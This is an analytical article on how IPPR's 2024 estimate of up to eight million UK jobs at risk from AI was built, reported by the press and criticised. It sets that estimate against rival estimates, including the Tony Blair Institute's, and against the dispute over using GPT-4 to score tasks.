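# Reception and criticism of Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan and Carsten Jung's estimate of eight million UK jobs at risk from AI

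## How the March 2024 report reached eight million

The estimate that artificial intelligence could cost the United Kingdom up to eight million jobs comes from the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a London think tank that describes itself as progressive. In *Transformed by AI*, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan (2024) examined how generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that can read and produce text, code and data, might change British jobs. In the worst of their six scenarios, 7.9 million jobs disappear and the economy produces the same amount as before. In the best, no jobs are lost and output rises by 13.4 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. IPPR rounded the worst case up to eight million in the title of its press release, *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI* (2024).

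Carsten Jung, then a senior economist at IPPR, had worked at the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund. Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan, then a senior research fellow, had left a computer science doctorate at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, to work on the social effects of AI. These details come from the think tank's staff pages, *Carsten Jung* and *Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan*.

The report used an existing approach, the task-exposure method, in which a researcher splits jobs into tasks, judges which tasks AI could affect, and adds up the results by occupation and then for the whole economy. IPPR's immediate model was *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study of American jobs by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. The study counted a task as exposed if a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could cut the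 time it takes by at least half without loss of quality. It offered this as a proxy for economic impact "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects". Estimating job losses from exposure therefore requires an assumption about what employers do with the time they save. The eight million figure depends at least as much on that assumption as on the scoring of tasks.

### Scoring 22,000 tasks

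The tasks came from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Britain classifies occupations differently, so IPPR needed a table linking the two systems. Day, Dickerson and colleagues (2023) had built one in *Mapping UK SOC2020 to O*NET* and shared it with IPPR. They matched 412 British occupations to the 1,016 in O*NET. Software compared the job titles, and a human expert made the final choice. For 168 of the British occupations, they chose a single American counterpart. The average was 2.8 counterparts per British occupation, and the highest was 38. Each British job in IPPR's data therefore has the task list of one American job or a blend of several.

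Jung and Srinivasa Desikan then used GPT-4, at that time OpenAI's leading model, to assess about 22,000 tasks. For each one, they gave it the task and the occupation and asked whether a person using GPT-4 or something similar could do the task at least 50 per cent faster, allowing only a yes or no answer. An occupation's exposure is the weighted share of its tasks for which the answer was yes. Exposure in this sense is much weaker than automation, since a person still does the work in most cases, and Jung and Srinivasa Desikan note that a count of fully automatable tasks would be significantly lower.

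They scored every task twice. The first pass covered "here and now" AI, meaning generative AI such as GPT-4 as people used it in early 2024, with little change to how firms work. The second covered integrated AI, meaning a GPT-4-level model connected to a firm's data and software and able to take actions such as placing an order or making a booking. For the second pass, they gave GPT-4 a description of this imagined system, which had access to the internet, stored data, images, video and other programs.

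Jung and Srinivasa Desikan also instructed GPT-4 to answer no if a task involved exercising authority, usually required significant empathy, or carried high stakes. The same applied if someone would first have to re-engineer the work substantially, for example by installing cameras or recording information that nobody had recorded before. They wanted these instructions to exclude a later phase of adoption that would need new social norms or regulation as well as new software.

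Srinivasa Desikan and Jung class analysing sales trends, a task for marketing directors, as exposed to both "here and now" and integrated AI, for example. Preparing reports on pupils, a task for secondary school teachers, is exposed only to integrated AI, because a model with access to school records could speed it up a lot. Fitting windows, a task for carpenters, is exposed to neither, and nor is moderating a university classroom discussion. They grant that one could technically imagine AI moderating a discussion in a virtual classroom, but they class this as a social task that would need to be completely redesigned.

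They compared a sample of GPT-4's answers with their own judgement, then weighted the results by hours worked. Exposure was 11 per cent for "here and now" AI and 59 per cent for integrated AI. Exposure to "here and now" AI was concentrated in back-office work and was highest, at 69 per cent, for personal assistants and other secretaries. Exposure to integrated AI spread across most of the knowledge economy, covering 78 per cent of organisational and strategic tasks, 40 per cent of interpersonal tasks and 10 per cent of manual tasks.

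The eight million figure rests entirely on the 59 per cent estimate. Both that estimate and the 11 per cent one assume a model at the level of GPT-4, but they differ in how thoroughly firms integrate it into their operations. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan say that deeper integration "is not a given".

### Turning saved time into lost jobs

Suppose an office employs 100 secretaries who spend 60 per cent of their hours on exposed tasks. If AI halves the time those tasks take, work that used to take 100 hours will take 70, with 30 spent on exposed tasks and 40 on the rest. The employer can then keep 70 secretaries and get the same output, or keep all 100 and get about 43 per cent more (100/70), and exposure is 60 per cent either way.

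IPPR calls the first response displacement and the second augmentation. Its full-displacement scenario applies displacement to every exposed job in the country, its full-augmentation scenario applies augmentation to all of them, and its central scenario mixes the two. IPPR models each scenario for two kinds of AI, which gives six results.

| Scenario | Jobs lost, "here and now" AI | Output gain, "here and now" AI | Jobs lost, integrated AI | Output gain, integrated AI |
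|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full augmentation | 0 | £92bn (4 per cent of GDP) | 0 | £305bn (13.4 per cent) |
| Central | 545,000 | £64bn (3.1 per cent) | 4.4 million | £144bn (6.3 per cent) |
| Full displacement | 1.5 million | 0 | 7.9 million | 0 |

The figure of 3.1 per cent of GDP for £64bn looks like a mistake, though it does not affect the job estimates. The other rows imply a GDP of about £2.3 trillion, which would make £64bn 2.8 per cent.

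The central scenario assumes that if an occupation's exposure to AI is above 40 per cent, demand for what it produces stays fixed and fewer people do the work. Below that cut-off, everybody stays and produces more. If AI halves the time for exposed work, an occupation at 41 per cent therefore loses about a fifth of its workers, while one at 39 per cent loses none. Even with "here and now" AI, the central scenario removes about a third of jobs in administrative occupations, while most other groups lose few or none.

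### A rough check on the arithmetic

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan do not show how they got from 59 per cent exposure to 7.9 million jobs. The calculations below are a reconstruction from published figures, not IPPR's own.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimated that 32.98 million people were in employment from December 2023 to February 2024. If 59 per cent of their work is exposed, that is equivalent to about 19.5 million jobs. How much of that work AI frees depends on what "50 per cent faster" means. If it means half the time, the saving is equivalent to 9.7 million jobs. If it means one and a half times the speed, arguably the more natural reading, a three-hour task takes two hours, so the saving is a third, or 6.5 million jobs. The published figure of 7.9 million lies between the two.

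The two readings differ by 3.2 million jobs, more than double IPPR's worst case for "here and now" AI. The report cites Eloundou and colleagues as its model, and they clearly set the threshold at half the time. But IPPR used the looser phrase in its question to GPT-4.

The figure of 7.9 million implies that AI saves about 41 per cent of the time spent on exposed work. The figures for "here and now" AI, 11 per cent exposure and 1.5 million jobs, imply about the same saving. IPPR therefore probably applied one rule to both, though it is hard to say which. A saving of half the time would fit if the calculation covered only about 27 million workers, perhaps because it left out the self-employed. If AI let people do exposed work one and a half times as fast, the figure would require about 40 million workers, more than the country has. The full-displacement figure is roughly exposure multiplied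 by employment and by a time saving of a bit under half, with no model of hiring, prices or demand.

The 4.4 million in the central scenario is harder to reproduce. It is 56 per cent of the full-displacement losses, so occupations below the 40 per cent threshold should account for the other 44 per cent of exposed work. But those occupations are by definition no more than 40 per cent exposed, while the average for the economy is 59 per cent. For the figures to be consistent, they would have to make up about two-thirds of all employment, and the remaining third would have to be around 95 per cent exposed. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan report nearly the reverse, that two-thirds of jobs are "highly exposed" to integrated AI, and elsewhere they use 40 per cent as the mark of high exposure. Either they used a different threshold for integrated AI or they made a further adjustment that they don't mention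 in their note on the scenarios. The rule as printed would give a central figure of at least six million.

If 25 million people could produce what 33 million produce now, keeping all 33 million at work should raise output by about 31 per cent, but IPPR's best case is 13.4 per cent. The difference probably arises because IPPR values the extra output in proportion to each job's wage, and wages make up only part of GDP. The two extremes are therefore less symmetrical than the example of the secretaries might suggest.

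Both extremes also take the 50 per cent threshold as the exact size of the gain. GPT-4 had only classified tasks by whether they could be done at least that much faster, and Jung and Srinivasa Desikan "assume that this is exactly what happens". A task that AI could finish almost instantly counts the same as one that only just qualifies, and a task that AI could speed up by 40 per cent is counted as no gain. Eloundou and colleagues had called their own threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and chose it partly because annotators would find it easy to interpret. They guessed that real savings would be smaller than their estimates.

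### How the authors framed the scenarios

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan described the scenarios as tools for thinking through how things could plausibly go under given assumptions, "not predictions". They called full displacement "extreme, merely for illustrative purposes", and used it to make the point that a country could adopt AI on a vast scale without any increase in output.

All six scenarios assume that firms use generative AI wherever it can be used, although Srinivasa Desikan and Jung expected large firms to move faster than small ones. The full-displacement scenario, which produced the figure of 7.9 million, also assumes that total demand for goods and services stays the same, so cheaper production never leads to more sales, and that people who lose their jobs find no new work. Srinivasa Desikan and Jung say in the same passage that displaced people could move to other jobs. The figure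 is therefore a count of the work that firms could shed if nothing else in the economy adjusted, not an estimate of how many people would end up unemployed. They did not give a year by which the losses would arrive.

The task scores, on the other hand, are fairly conservative. They exclude anything involving authority, empathy or high stakes, and they assume no model better than GPT-4. The "worst case" therefore combines cautious assumptions about the technology with extreme ones about how employers and the wider economy respond. The figure could seem too low to someone who expected much stronger AI, or far too high to someone who expected displaced workers to find other jobs.

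For the central scenario, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan examined where displaced workers might go. They compared written descriptions of the tasks in different occupations, considering only tasks that AI could not take over, and paired each shrinking occupation with similar ones at about the same level of seniority. Elementary administration occupations would receive an inflow of more than 75 per cent of their existing workforce, and some hospitality jobs about 50 per cent. They assumed no extra demand in the receiving occupations, so the newcomers would push wages down or share the existing hours. They accepted that AI had not yet had significant effects on employment, and that past technologies had created new jobs as they destroyed old ones. But they worried that this transition might happen faster than earlier ones, which took decades and let a new generation enter different work from their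 parents.

In their account, policy, along with firms' choices about design and adoption, determines which outcome occurs. Jung still put it that way ten months later in IPPR's *Government's AI Action Plan is a first step* (2025), where the possible outcomes ranged from eight million job losses and no GDP gains to no job losses and gains of up to £306bn a year. But the calculation doesn't include any policy. The scenarios differ only in their assumptions about demand and about how employers use the time they save. It is reasonable to argue that government could steer employers from one response to the other, but that is a separate argument, and the six results would be the same if it were wrong.

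Desikan and Jung called their programme a "job-centric industrial strategy". Its most distinctive element is ringfencing, which means keeping a person involved in certain tasks even where AI could do them. They suggested, for instance, that people should oversee medical diagnoses and deliver them to patients, and that people should continue to do much of the work in early-years education. They wanted tax incentives or subsidies for firms that use AI to augment jobs, and an end to tax advantages for automation. They also wanted government to help create jobs with low exposure to AI in social care and mental health, where services are short of staff, and in the green economy, where more of the tasks are manual. They cited a figure from the Committee on Climate Change, the government's statutory adviser, that the green economy could create up to 725,000 jobs by 2030, but thought this might not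 be enough for the disruption that integrated AI could bring.

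## Headlines and the government's response in March 2024

IPPR published the report at 00:01 on 27 March 2024, and within a day the figure of eight million had appeared in newspapers as far away as Tokyo. Journalists could ask for an embargoed copy of the report, but much of what they printed, including the quotations from Jung and Srinivasa Desikan, came from the press release. The press release left out some of the report's caveats.

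### From the report to the press release

In the headline of its press release, IPPR said up to eight million jobs were at risk "unless government acts". Further down, it listed the results of all six scenarios, a wide range with eight million at the top and a central case of 4.4 million. It called the three scenarios for integrated AI "illustrative".

IPPR left out Jung and Srinivasa Desikan's statements that their scenarios were not predictions and that full displacement was extreme. It also left out the assumption that people who lose their jobs find no new work, which greatly affects what "7.9 million job losses" means.

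The release also changed the meaning of exposure. IPPR wrote that the share of exposed tasks could rise from 11 per cent to "AI doing 59 per cent of tasks". In the report, exposed tasks are those a person could do faster with AI's help. IPPR gave this correct definition in the notes to editors at the bottom of the release, but few journalists seem to have used it.

IPPR also said that the worst case was "a real possibility" if the government did not act and companies were left to their own devices. The report contains no such statement about full displacement. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan did argue in it that the better outcomes would require a broad set of targeted policies, which implies that inaction would lead to a worse outcome, but not necessarily to the loss of 7.9 million jobs. They had described that scenario as merely illustrative, which is hard to reconcile with "a real possibility".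 Without a reason to do otherwise, firms might well cut staff rather than expand output. But losing all 7.9 million jobs would also require universal adoption, flat demand and no new work for anyone displaced, and government inaction alone would not cause all of that.

Jung's comments were more balanced than the headlines. Jung said that generative AI could cause big disruption in the labour market or "hugely boost economic growth", and that it could transform knowledge work over the next five years. Jung also said that "technology isn't destiny and a jobs apocalypse is not inevitable", because government, employers and unions could still make "crucial design decisions", but warned that "if they don't act soon, it may be too late."

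Srinivasa Desikan said that AI could heavily affect copywriters, graphic designers and personal assistants, that the country was "at a sliding doors moment", and that all workers should benefit, "not just the big tech corporations". "Sliding doors" alludes to a 1998 film in which a woman's life takes two different courses depending on whether she catches a train. Most of the coverage also reported two outcomes.

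Jung and Srinivasa Desikan wrote in the report that they did not expect an immediate "job apocalypse". The press release called it "not inevitable", which is a weaker reassurance. Headline writers then used "apocalypse" without the denial, often in quotation marks that made it look like IPPR's forecast.

### What the newspapers kept

The OECD runs a monitor that collects news about possible harms from AI. Its page on this story, *Up to 8 Million UK Jobs at Risk from AI Automation* (2024), lists about thirty headlines, nearly all from 26 to 28 March. Two of them, from the Indian outlets Oneindia and Firstpost, mention policy. Another two, from the Mirror and the Daily Star, include the words "worst case scenario". Most of the others qualify the eight million figure only with "could", "up to" or "at risk".

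The Guardian's headline was "AI 'apocalypse' could take away almost 8m jobs in UK, says report". The article identified this as the worst-case scenario but gave a horizon of three to five years. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan set no date for any of their scenarios. They mentioned three to five years in the report while citing the investment bank Goldman Sachs on when chief executives expected AI to affect their businesses.

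*Up to eight million UK jobs at risk from AI, report says* (Landi, 2024), a story from the Press Association news agency that ran in the Independent, used the phrase "worst case scenario" in its first sentence. It also reported the best case, including the figure of £306bn a year, but not the central one. Landi wrote that AI automation could replace as many as 59 per cent of tasks "if no intervention occurs", which attaches the condition to the wrong number, because the 59 per cent would be the same whatever the government did.

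The central scenario got more attention in the financial press. City AM's *AI could add £144bn to GDP over next five years* opened with the two extremes and then presented the loss of 4.4 million jobs as "more likely, according to IPPR". Jung and Srinivasa Desikan had not attached probabilities to their scenarios, but they had called this one central and said that they mostly focused on it, so the inference was fair. City AM also wrote that 59 per cent of jobs were at risk, although the report's figure was for tasks, and then that AI would replace all the jobs at risk, which it put at 7.9 million. The two figures are inconsistent, because 59 per cent of British jobs would be more than 19 million. The five years in the headline probably came from Jung's remark about knowledge work.

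The technology news site TNW led instead with the worst case for "here and now" AI in *1.5M UK jobs now at risk from AI, report finds* (2024). It gave the 7.9 million figure as the worst case for a future in which firms had integrated the technology more deeply. This was arguably the best choice of emphasis, since it gave priority to the AI that people were already using. But 1.5 million was nearly three times the central estimate of 545,000 for the same technology, which TNW did not report.

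Big Issue ran one of the most alarming headlines, *'Job apocalypse'*, and compared 7.9 million losses to every full-time NHS worker losing their job five times over. The headline was a poor guide to the article, which gave all three scenarios for integrated AI, quoted both authors at length and noted that wage gains could be more than 30 per cent or nil. Personnel Today, a trade publication for human resources managers, also described a middle scenario, but with more than 800,000 jobs lost and gains of £260bn a year. Those numbers match neither of the central cases in the report or the release, and their source is unclear.

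Many outlets also merged two separate findings about who would be affected. The Guardian, Sky News and the i newspaper each paired the eight million figure with a warning about women, young people or low-skilled workers. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan did find that "here and now" AI would mainly affect secretarial and administrative work, which women are more likely to do, and jobs with medium or low pay. But the eight million figure was for the second wave, integrated AI, where they found exposure fairly evenly spread across wage levels, with barristers and financial managers among the jobs that became more exposed. IPPR had encouraged the confusion by placing the point about women and back-office jobs directly under the eight million headline, though it explained in the body of the release that the second wave would reach higher earners.

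### How Bloomberg turned the worst case into a forecast

Bloomberg, the financial news agency, changed the figure's meaning the most. Its story by Anghel (2024), which *Fortune* titled *AI ‘apocalypse’ could wipe out 8 million jobs in the U.K*, began close to IPPR's own headline, with as many as eight million workers at risk "with current government policy". Further down, the story turned that risk into a prediction: "Without any policy changes, researchers estimated AI will wipe out 8 million jobs".

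This makes eight million a baseline, the outcome a forecaster expects if policy stays as it is. IPPR produced no baseline. Its central scenario is the closest to one, and replacing it with the worst case adds 3.5 million job losses and removes £144bn a year of extra output. This reading also gives government a role it does not have in the calculation.

IPPR encouraged much of this reading. It had presented the scenarios for integrated AI as "depending on policy choices", put the largest loss under a headline about government action, and called that loss a real possibility if government did not act. Readers could easily infer that good policy would lead to the best case and no policy to the worst. IPPR also wanted a new industrial strategy, which gave it an obvious reason to connect the most alarming number to inaction. But Anghel chose the words "will" and "estimated" and left out the central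 case, which was in the release.

The reading spread quickly. Robson (2024) wrote on the same day, in *AI ‘job apocalypse’ could displace eight million UK jobs, warns study* for the business technology publication Verdict, that IPPR's researchers had estimated that AI "will wipe out" eight million jobs if policy did not change, and gave no other scenario. Bloomberg's headline, which Bloomberg Law ran as *UK Stands to Lose 8 Million Jobs From AI, Analysis Warns* (2024), also appeared in the Japan Times, Canada's Financial Post and Singapore's Business Times. "Stands to lose" is much stronger than "up to". Firstpost went further, presenting the maximum estimate as a minimum by saying that the UK "will lose over 8 million jobs".

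### "Hugely speculative"

The Conservative government was relying on AI to improve Britain's weak productivity. Jeremy Hunt, the chancellor, had just announced £800 million for technology and AI in the public sector, and in February ministers had promised more than £90 million for AI research centres. They had not proposed any legislation specifically about AI.

A spokesperson for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was responsible for AI policy, told the Press Association that the research was "hugely speculative" and that there were "numerous reports which also predict AI will spark a huge creation in jobs". According to Landi, the department added that AI already contributed more than £3.7 billion a year to the economy and that the government had invested £290 million in skills and talent since 2018. It also said that guidance on the AI skills people need would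 follow later in the year.

"Hugely speculative" is a fair description of the 7.9 million figure, given the assumptions behind it, but it is weaker as a criticism of the report, because Jung and Srinivasa Desikan had said much the same about that scenario. The word "also" in the department's statement implies that IPPR had made a prediction. Bloomberg had presented the scenario as a prediction, but the authors had not. The department did not identify any assumption or data that it thought was wrong, so its statement was not a criticism of the task-exposure method.

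The point about job creation has more substance, and it is a fair objection to the whole range of IPPR's six scenarios, the central case as much as the worst. The number of jobs does not rise in any of them. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan discussed job creation but did not model it. A reader of the headline results could easily conclude that, at best, AI would leave employment unchanged.

The department had no estimate of its own. In January 2024, Baroness Moyo, a Conservative peer, had asked how many jobs the government expected AI to replace between 2024 and 2030. Viscount Camrose, a junior minister in the department, gave no number. In his answer, republished by the website Parallel Parliament as *Employment* (2024), he called AI a potential "net creator of jobs" and cited more than 200,000 vacancies requiring AI skills. Those vacancies don't show whether total employment will rise or fall.

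Camrose also cited the accountancy firm KPMG, which had estimated in 2023 that generative AI could perform around 2.5 per cent of tasks and would have some impact on 40 per cent of jobs. Two months before it dismissed IPPR's research, the department was using this estimate to argue that AI's effect would be small. KPMG's 2.5 per cent and IPPR's 59 per cent measure different things, since a tool can speed up far more tasks than it can perform alone. But both are judgements about what AI could do at work, and the department called only IPPR's speculative.

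### A union and a free-market think tank

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation to which most British unions belong, welcomed the report. Kate Bell, its assistant general secretary, told the Morning Star, a left-wing daily, that the risk of job losses was real "but it doesn't have to be this way". Bell wanted employers to consult workers and bargain with unions over how they introduced AI, and the government to pay for retraining and update employment law. The TUC was already campaigning on this, and in September 2023 it had set up a taskforce to draft an AI and employment bill, which it hoped to publish in 2024. Bell did not defend the figure of eight million, and the argument for these measures would be the same if one million jobs were at risk.

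The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, instead welcomed the prospect of job losses. In a blog post, *If people lose their jobs to AI they'll do.....something else*, it argued that the whole purpose of technology is to destroy jobs, and that "the more destroyed the richer we shall collectively be". On this view, if AI takes over the work of eight million people, they can make something else, and the country has the old output as well as the new. The post introduces a news summary of the report with the words "From IPPR", so it was partly disputing the headline.

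This objection challenges the eight million figure but not the scoring of tasks. In effect, it rejects the assumption that displaced people find no new work. If they do find it, total output rises and most of the long-term unemployment disappears. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan doubted that people would move smoothly into other jobs, and their main historical example was the mechanisation of British textile work from the late eighteenth century. Women had done much of this work at home, and many of them did not find other work when it moved into factories. According to an estimate the pair cite, women's share of employment did not return to its earlier peak until the 1980s. The institute is probably right about the long-run outcome for an economy, but the textile workers' experience suggests that reaching it can take longer than a working life.

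## Other estimates and the dispute over asking GPT-4, 2023 to 2024

Several large numbers about AI and jobs were already in circulation by March 2024. The best-known of these estimates measure exposure or the risk of automation, while IPPR's 7.9 million is a count of lost jobs, a difference that was easy to miss.

### Three earlier estimates

The most famous estimate came from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), its economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani estimated that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide to automation. They had estimated that AI could take over about 18 per cent of the world's work, and they converted that share into full-time jobs. The work is spread across parts of a much larger number of jobs.

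Briggs and Kodnani used a separate rule to estimate job losses in the United States. They assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs where at least half of the tasks were exposed and would complement most of the others. Under this rule, AI would replace 7 per cent of workers, complement 63 per cent and leave 30 per cent unaffected. They expected most of the displaced workers to find other work. The rule resembles the 40 per cent cut-off in IPPR's central scenario. Seven per cent of British workers would be about 2.3 million people, though applying a US percentage to Britain gives only a rough figure.

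The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reported in its *Employment Outlook 2023* that occupations at the highest risk of automation made up about 27 per cent of employment in its member countries. The figure covers all automation technologies, including robots. Before ChatGPT came out, experts had rated how easily machines could replicate about 100 skills and abilities, and the OECD relied on those ratings.

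In January 2024, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published *Gen-AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, by Mauro Cazzaniga and colleagues. They estimated that about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies were highly exposed to AI, and split these by whether AI was likely to complement the worker. Jobs it was likely to complement, such as those of surgeons and judges, made up 27 per cent of employment, and the rest, such as clerical jobs, made up 33 per cent. Only the second group is at much risk of displacement, and the IMF did not estimate how many of those jobs would be lost.

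The closest rival to IPPR's estimate came eight months later. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* (2024) estimated that AI could ultimately displace 1 to 3 million British jobs.

| Estimate | What it counts | Where | Period | Result | Exposure or job loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, March 2023 | Work AI could automate, expressed as full-time jobs | World | No date | 300 million | Exposure |
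| OECD, 2023 | Employment in occupations at highest risk from any automation technology | OECD countries | No date | 27 per cent | Risk of automation |
| IMF, January 2024 | Jobs in highly exposed occupations | Advanced economies | No date | 60 per cent | Exposure |
| Jung and Srinivasa Desikan, March 2024 | Hours spent on tasks that integrated AI could speed up | UK | No date | 59 per cent | Exposure |
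| Jung and Srinivasa Desikan, March 2024 | Jobs lost to integrated AI | UK | No date | 4.4 million (central), 7.9 million (worst case) | Job loss |
| Tony Blair Institute, November 2024 | Private-sector jobs displaced | UK | Several decades | 1 to 3 million | Job loss, before people find new work |

### Why 59 per cent and 60 per cent are not the same finding

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan wrote that their 59 per cent was similar in size to the IMF's result, and added in a footnote that the method was different. The similarity means very little, because the IMF counts everybody in occupations above a cut-off, while IPPR counts hours within jobs. If every worker in Britain spent exactly 59 per cent of their time on exposed tasks, IPPR's measure would be 59 per cent, but the share of jobs above a cut-off would be either zero or 100 per cent.

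The IMF also used a different kind of score, based on an index by the American researchers Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans that links uses of AI, such as image recognition, to the human abilities each occupation needs. The Department for Education's *The impact of AI on UK jobs and training* had applied the same method to British jobs in 2023. The index ranks occupations against one another, and the IMF treats those above the median as highly exposed. Its 60 per cent figure therefore shows that workers in rich countries are concentrated in the more exposed half of occupations. The figure does not measure how much time AI would save them, and it would not change if AI improved at everything by the same amount.

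IPPR's nearest equivalent is its finding that two-thirds of jobs are highly exposed to integrated AI, but that figure also depends heavily on the threshold for high exposure. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025), a later study with its own task-based index, found that 94 per cent of British jobs had some exposure to large language models in 2023/24 but only 13 per cent had high exposure, with the threshold set at about half.

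Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, was still using the fund's estimate in October 2026, when she told its annual meetings that AI could affect 40 per cent of jobs worldwide and 60 per cent in wealthier countries (Koopman, 2026, *'Slow-moving tsunami'*). City AM's headline used the word "hit" for the 60 per cent, and the article did not mention that the IMF had expected AI to complement nearly half of those jobs. Koopman also cited an OECD finding from July 2026 that nearly four in five London jobs were highly exposed to generative AI. London has an unusual concentration of office work, but most of the gap between that figure and 13 per cent for the whole country must come from differences in definition.

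### The Tony Blair Institute's rival estimate

The Tony Blair Institute, much like IPPR, had a version of GPT-4 assess nearly 20,000 tasks from O*NET. It asked the model how much time AI could save on each task and what kind of tool would be needed, from free chatbots to expensive robots, rather than asking for a yes or no. It concluded that full adoption could save 23.8 per cent of working time in the private sector, equivalent to the annual output of 6 million workers.

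It then built four scenarios. "Tailwind" was the one it considered most likely.

| Scenario | Jobs displaced | Peak job losses in a year | Delay before new tasks appear | Peak rise in unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailwind | 1.5 million | About 100,000 | 5 years | 340,000 |
| Jet stream | 1.5 million | 137,000 | 3 years | 290,000 |
| Whirlwind | 3 million | 274,000 | 10 years | 1.5 million |
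| Breeze | 800,000 | 60,000 | 10 years | 400,000 |

The institute summarised the yearly peaks as 60,000 to 275,000, and compared them with an average of 450,000 redundancies a year in Britain over the previous decade. Its "best guess" was that unemployment would rise by the low hundreds of thousands at most and then fall back. This fits three of the four scenarios. In the fourth, the whirlwind scenario, unemployment roughly doubles by 2040, but the institute did not think this particularly likely.

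The gap between 1.5 million and IPPR's 7.9 million comes almost entirely from different assumptions about how employers would use the time saved, rather than from a disagreement about what AI can do. The institute estimated that AI could save 22.9 per cent of working time across the whole economy, including the public sector, which is equivalent to about 7.6 million jobs in a workforce of 33 million. IPPR's 7.9 million is about 24 per cent of the same workforce. If the institute had assumed, as IPPR did in its worst case, that employers turn every hour saved into job cuts, its headline could also have been "up to eight million".

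The institute then left out the public sector, which it had covered in a separate paper, reducing the number to 6 million. It also assumed that firms would turn only a quarter of the time they save into job cuts and use the rest to expand or develop new products, which leaves 1.5 million. In the whirlwind scenario, firms turn about half of that time into job cuts, leaving 3 million. Because adoption takes until about 2050, the losses arrive gradually, and many of those affected find new work before others lose their jobs. IPPR's worst case has no timetable and assumes no new work, so all 7.9 million losses remain.

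The two think tanks nearly agree on the time saved, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks. The institute included sensors and robots, while IPPR considered only generative AI. Both also asked GPT-4 similar questions about the same database, so any error the model makes consistently could appear in both results.

The institute's estimate depends most on the assumption that firms cut only a quarter, which has little support. The institute bases it partly on how firms have responded to falling demand in recessions. But a firm that keeps idle staff in a recession usually expects its customers to come back, and it has no such reason to keep people whose work AI has permanently taken over. The institute also relies on "other studies" of AI and jobs, citing IPPR's *Transformed by AI* in a footnote. It cites the report nowhere else and does not discuss the eight million figure in its account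 of job losses.

The citation fits poorly, because in IPPR's scenarios for integrated AI the share of saved time that becomes job cuts is zero, 56 per cent or 100 per cent. The footnote also links to what appears to be a copy of the Goldman Sachs report. That fits better, because the 7 per cent of American workers replaced is a little over a quarter of the 25 per cent of American work that Briggs and Kodnani considered exposed.

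The assumption about new jobs is also fairly hopeful. Gorsky (2024), in the technical annex to *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market*, found that new tasks had raised the demand for labour around a decade after productivity rose. The institute used that delay in its two gloomier scenarios. In the scenario it called most likely, it halved the delay to five years, reasoning that new technologies now spread faster. But faster adoption would also bring the job losses forward, so the gap between losses and new work might not shrink.

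Even so, the institute's method is better suited to the question most readers had about IPPR's number, which was how many people might be out of work and when. It includes dates and accounts for displaced people finding jobs. A sceptic could change the quarter to a half and see how the result changes, which is roughly what the whirlwind scenario does.

### Asking GPT-4 what GPT-4 can do

Both estimates rely on a language model to assess its own usefulness. The main public argument about this took place in July 2024, between the publication of the two reports. Critics were responding to a third report, the Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024), which Blair presented at a conference on 9 July. It estimated that AI could partly automate more than 40 per cent of public-sector tasks and save a fifth of workers' time. The institute suggested that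 the government could use the time saved to improve services or to cut around a million jobs.

The technology news site 404 Media reported the next day, in *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research*, that the prediction came largely from GPT-4. Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, called this "absurd" and compared it to writing down the answers from a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy. The institute had asked GPT-4 to classify each of 19,281 tasks by features that might determine whether AI could do it, then gave it those classifications in a second prompt. Bender replied that "no amount of remixing will turn it into a sound empirical basis", in comments that PC Gamer's *AI predicts that AI job automation is beneficial* (2024) quoted more fully.

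The institute replied on 12 July that it "did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results". It told PC Gamer that it had given the model a rubric and refined it on about 200 tasks, checking the output against experts' assessments and published studies, before applying it to the full database. It said it had "trained" a version of ChatGPT by prompting it, which is a loose use of the word because prompting doesn't change the underlying model. But checking the output on those tasks was a real safeguard, which the Magic 8 Ball comparison leaves out.

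In its paper, the Tony Blair Institute had also defended the approach as a form of the wisdom of crowds, the idea that many people's combined guesses can be more accurate than one expert's. On this view, GPT-4 was trained on so much human writing that its answer approximates a collective judgement. That might work for a question people had written about at length, but most of GPT-4's training text predates its release, so the people who wrote it had hardly any experience of the tool they were supposedly assessing.

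In the institute's one comparison with measured results, its estimated time savings of 24.7 per cent for management analysts and 19.5 per cent for project-management specialists were very close to what an experiment on related tasks had found. This is useful evidence, but it covers only two of more than 900 occupations. An experiment also measures only the tasks its designers chose, whereas the institute's figures are for all the work in a job.

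Dallas Card, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, made a deeper criticism in the blog post *Credible Estimates and Open Science*. Card agreed that the institute had "essentially just asked GPT-4", but thought that much of the mockery missed the larger problem, because it implied that human experts would have given a trustworthy answer. Some O*NET tasks are easy to judge, such as inserting new tumblers into a lock, which AI alone can't do. Others, such as compiling data on drainage and the location of structures for environmental reports, are much harder, because people already use software for them and better tools would change the task itself. Experts and models alike may be unable to judge such a task from one line of text, away from any workplace.

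This objection applies to IPPR and to anyone else who uses the task-exposure method. So does the objection, made in a Taipei Times column (2024), that O*NET describes American jobs and is a poor fit for the National Health Service. IPPR's table matching British occupations to American ones only partly solves the problem, because the task lists are still American.

Card did not want researchers to give up on language models altogether, but wanted extensive validation, enough detail for others to repeat the work, and ideally the intermediate data. IPPR meets some of this standard. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan printed the wording of their prompts, which is more than many think tanks would do, but their report gives the scores for only five individual tasks.

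### IPPR's agreement checks

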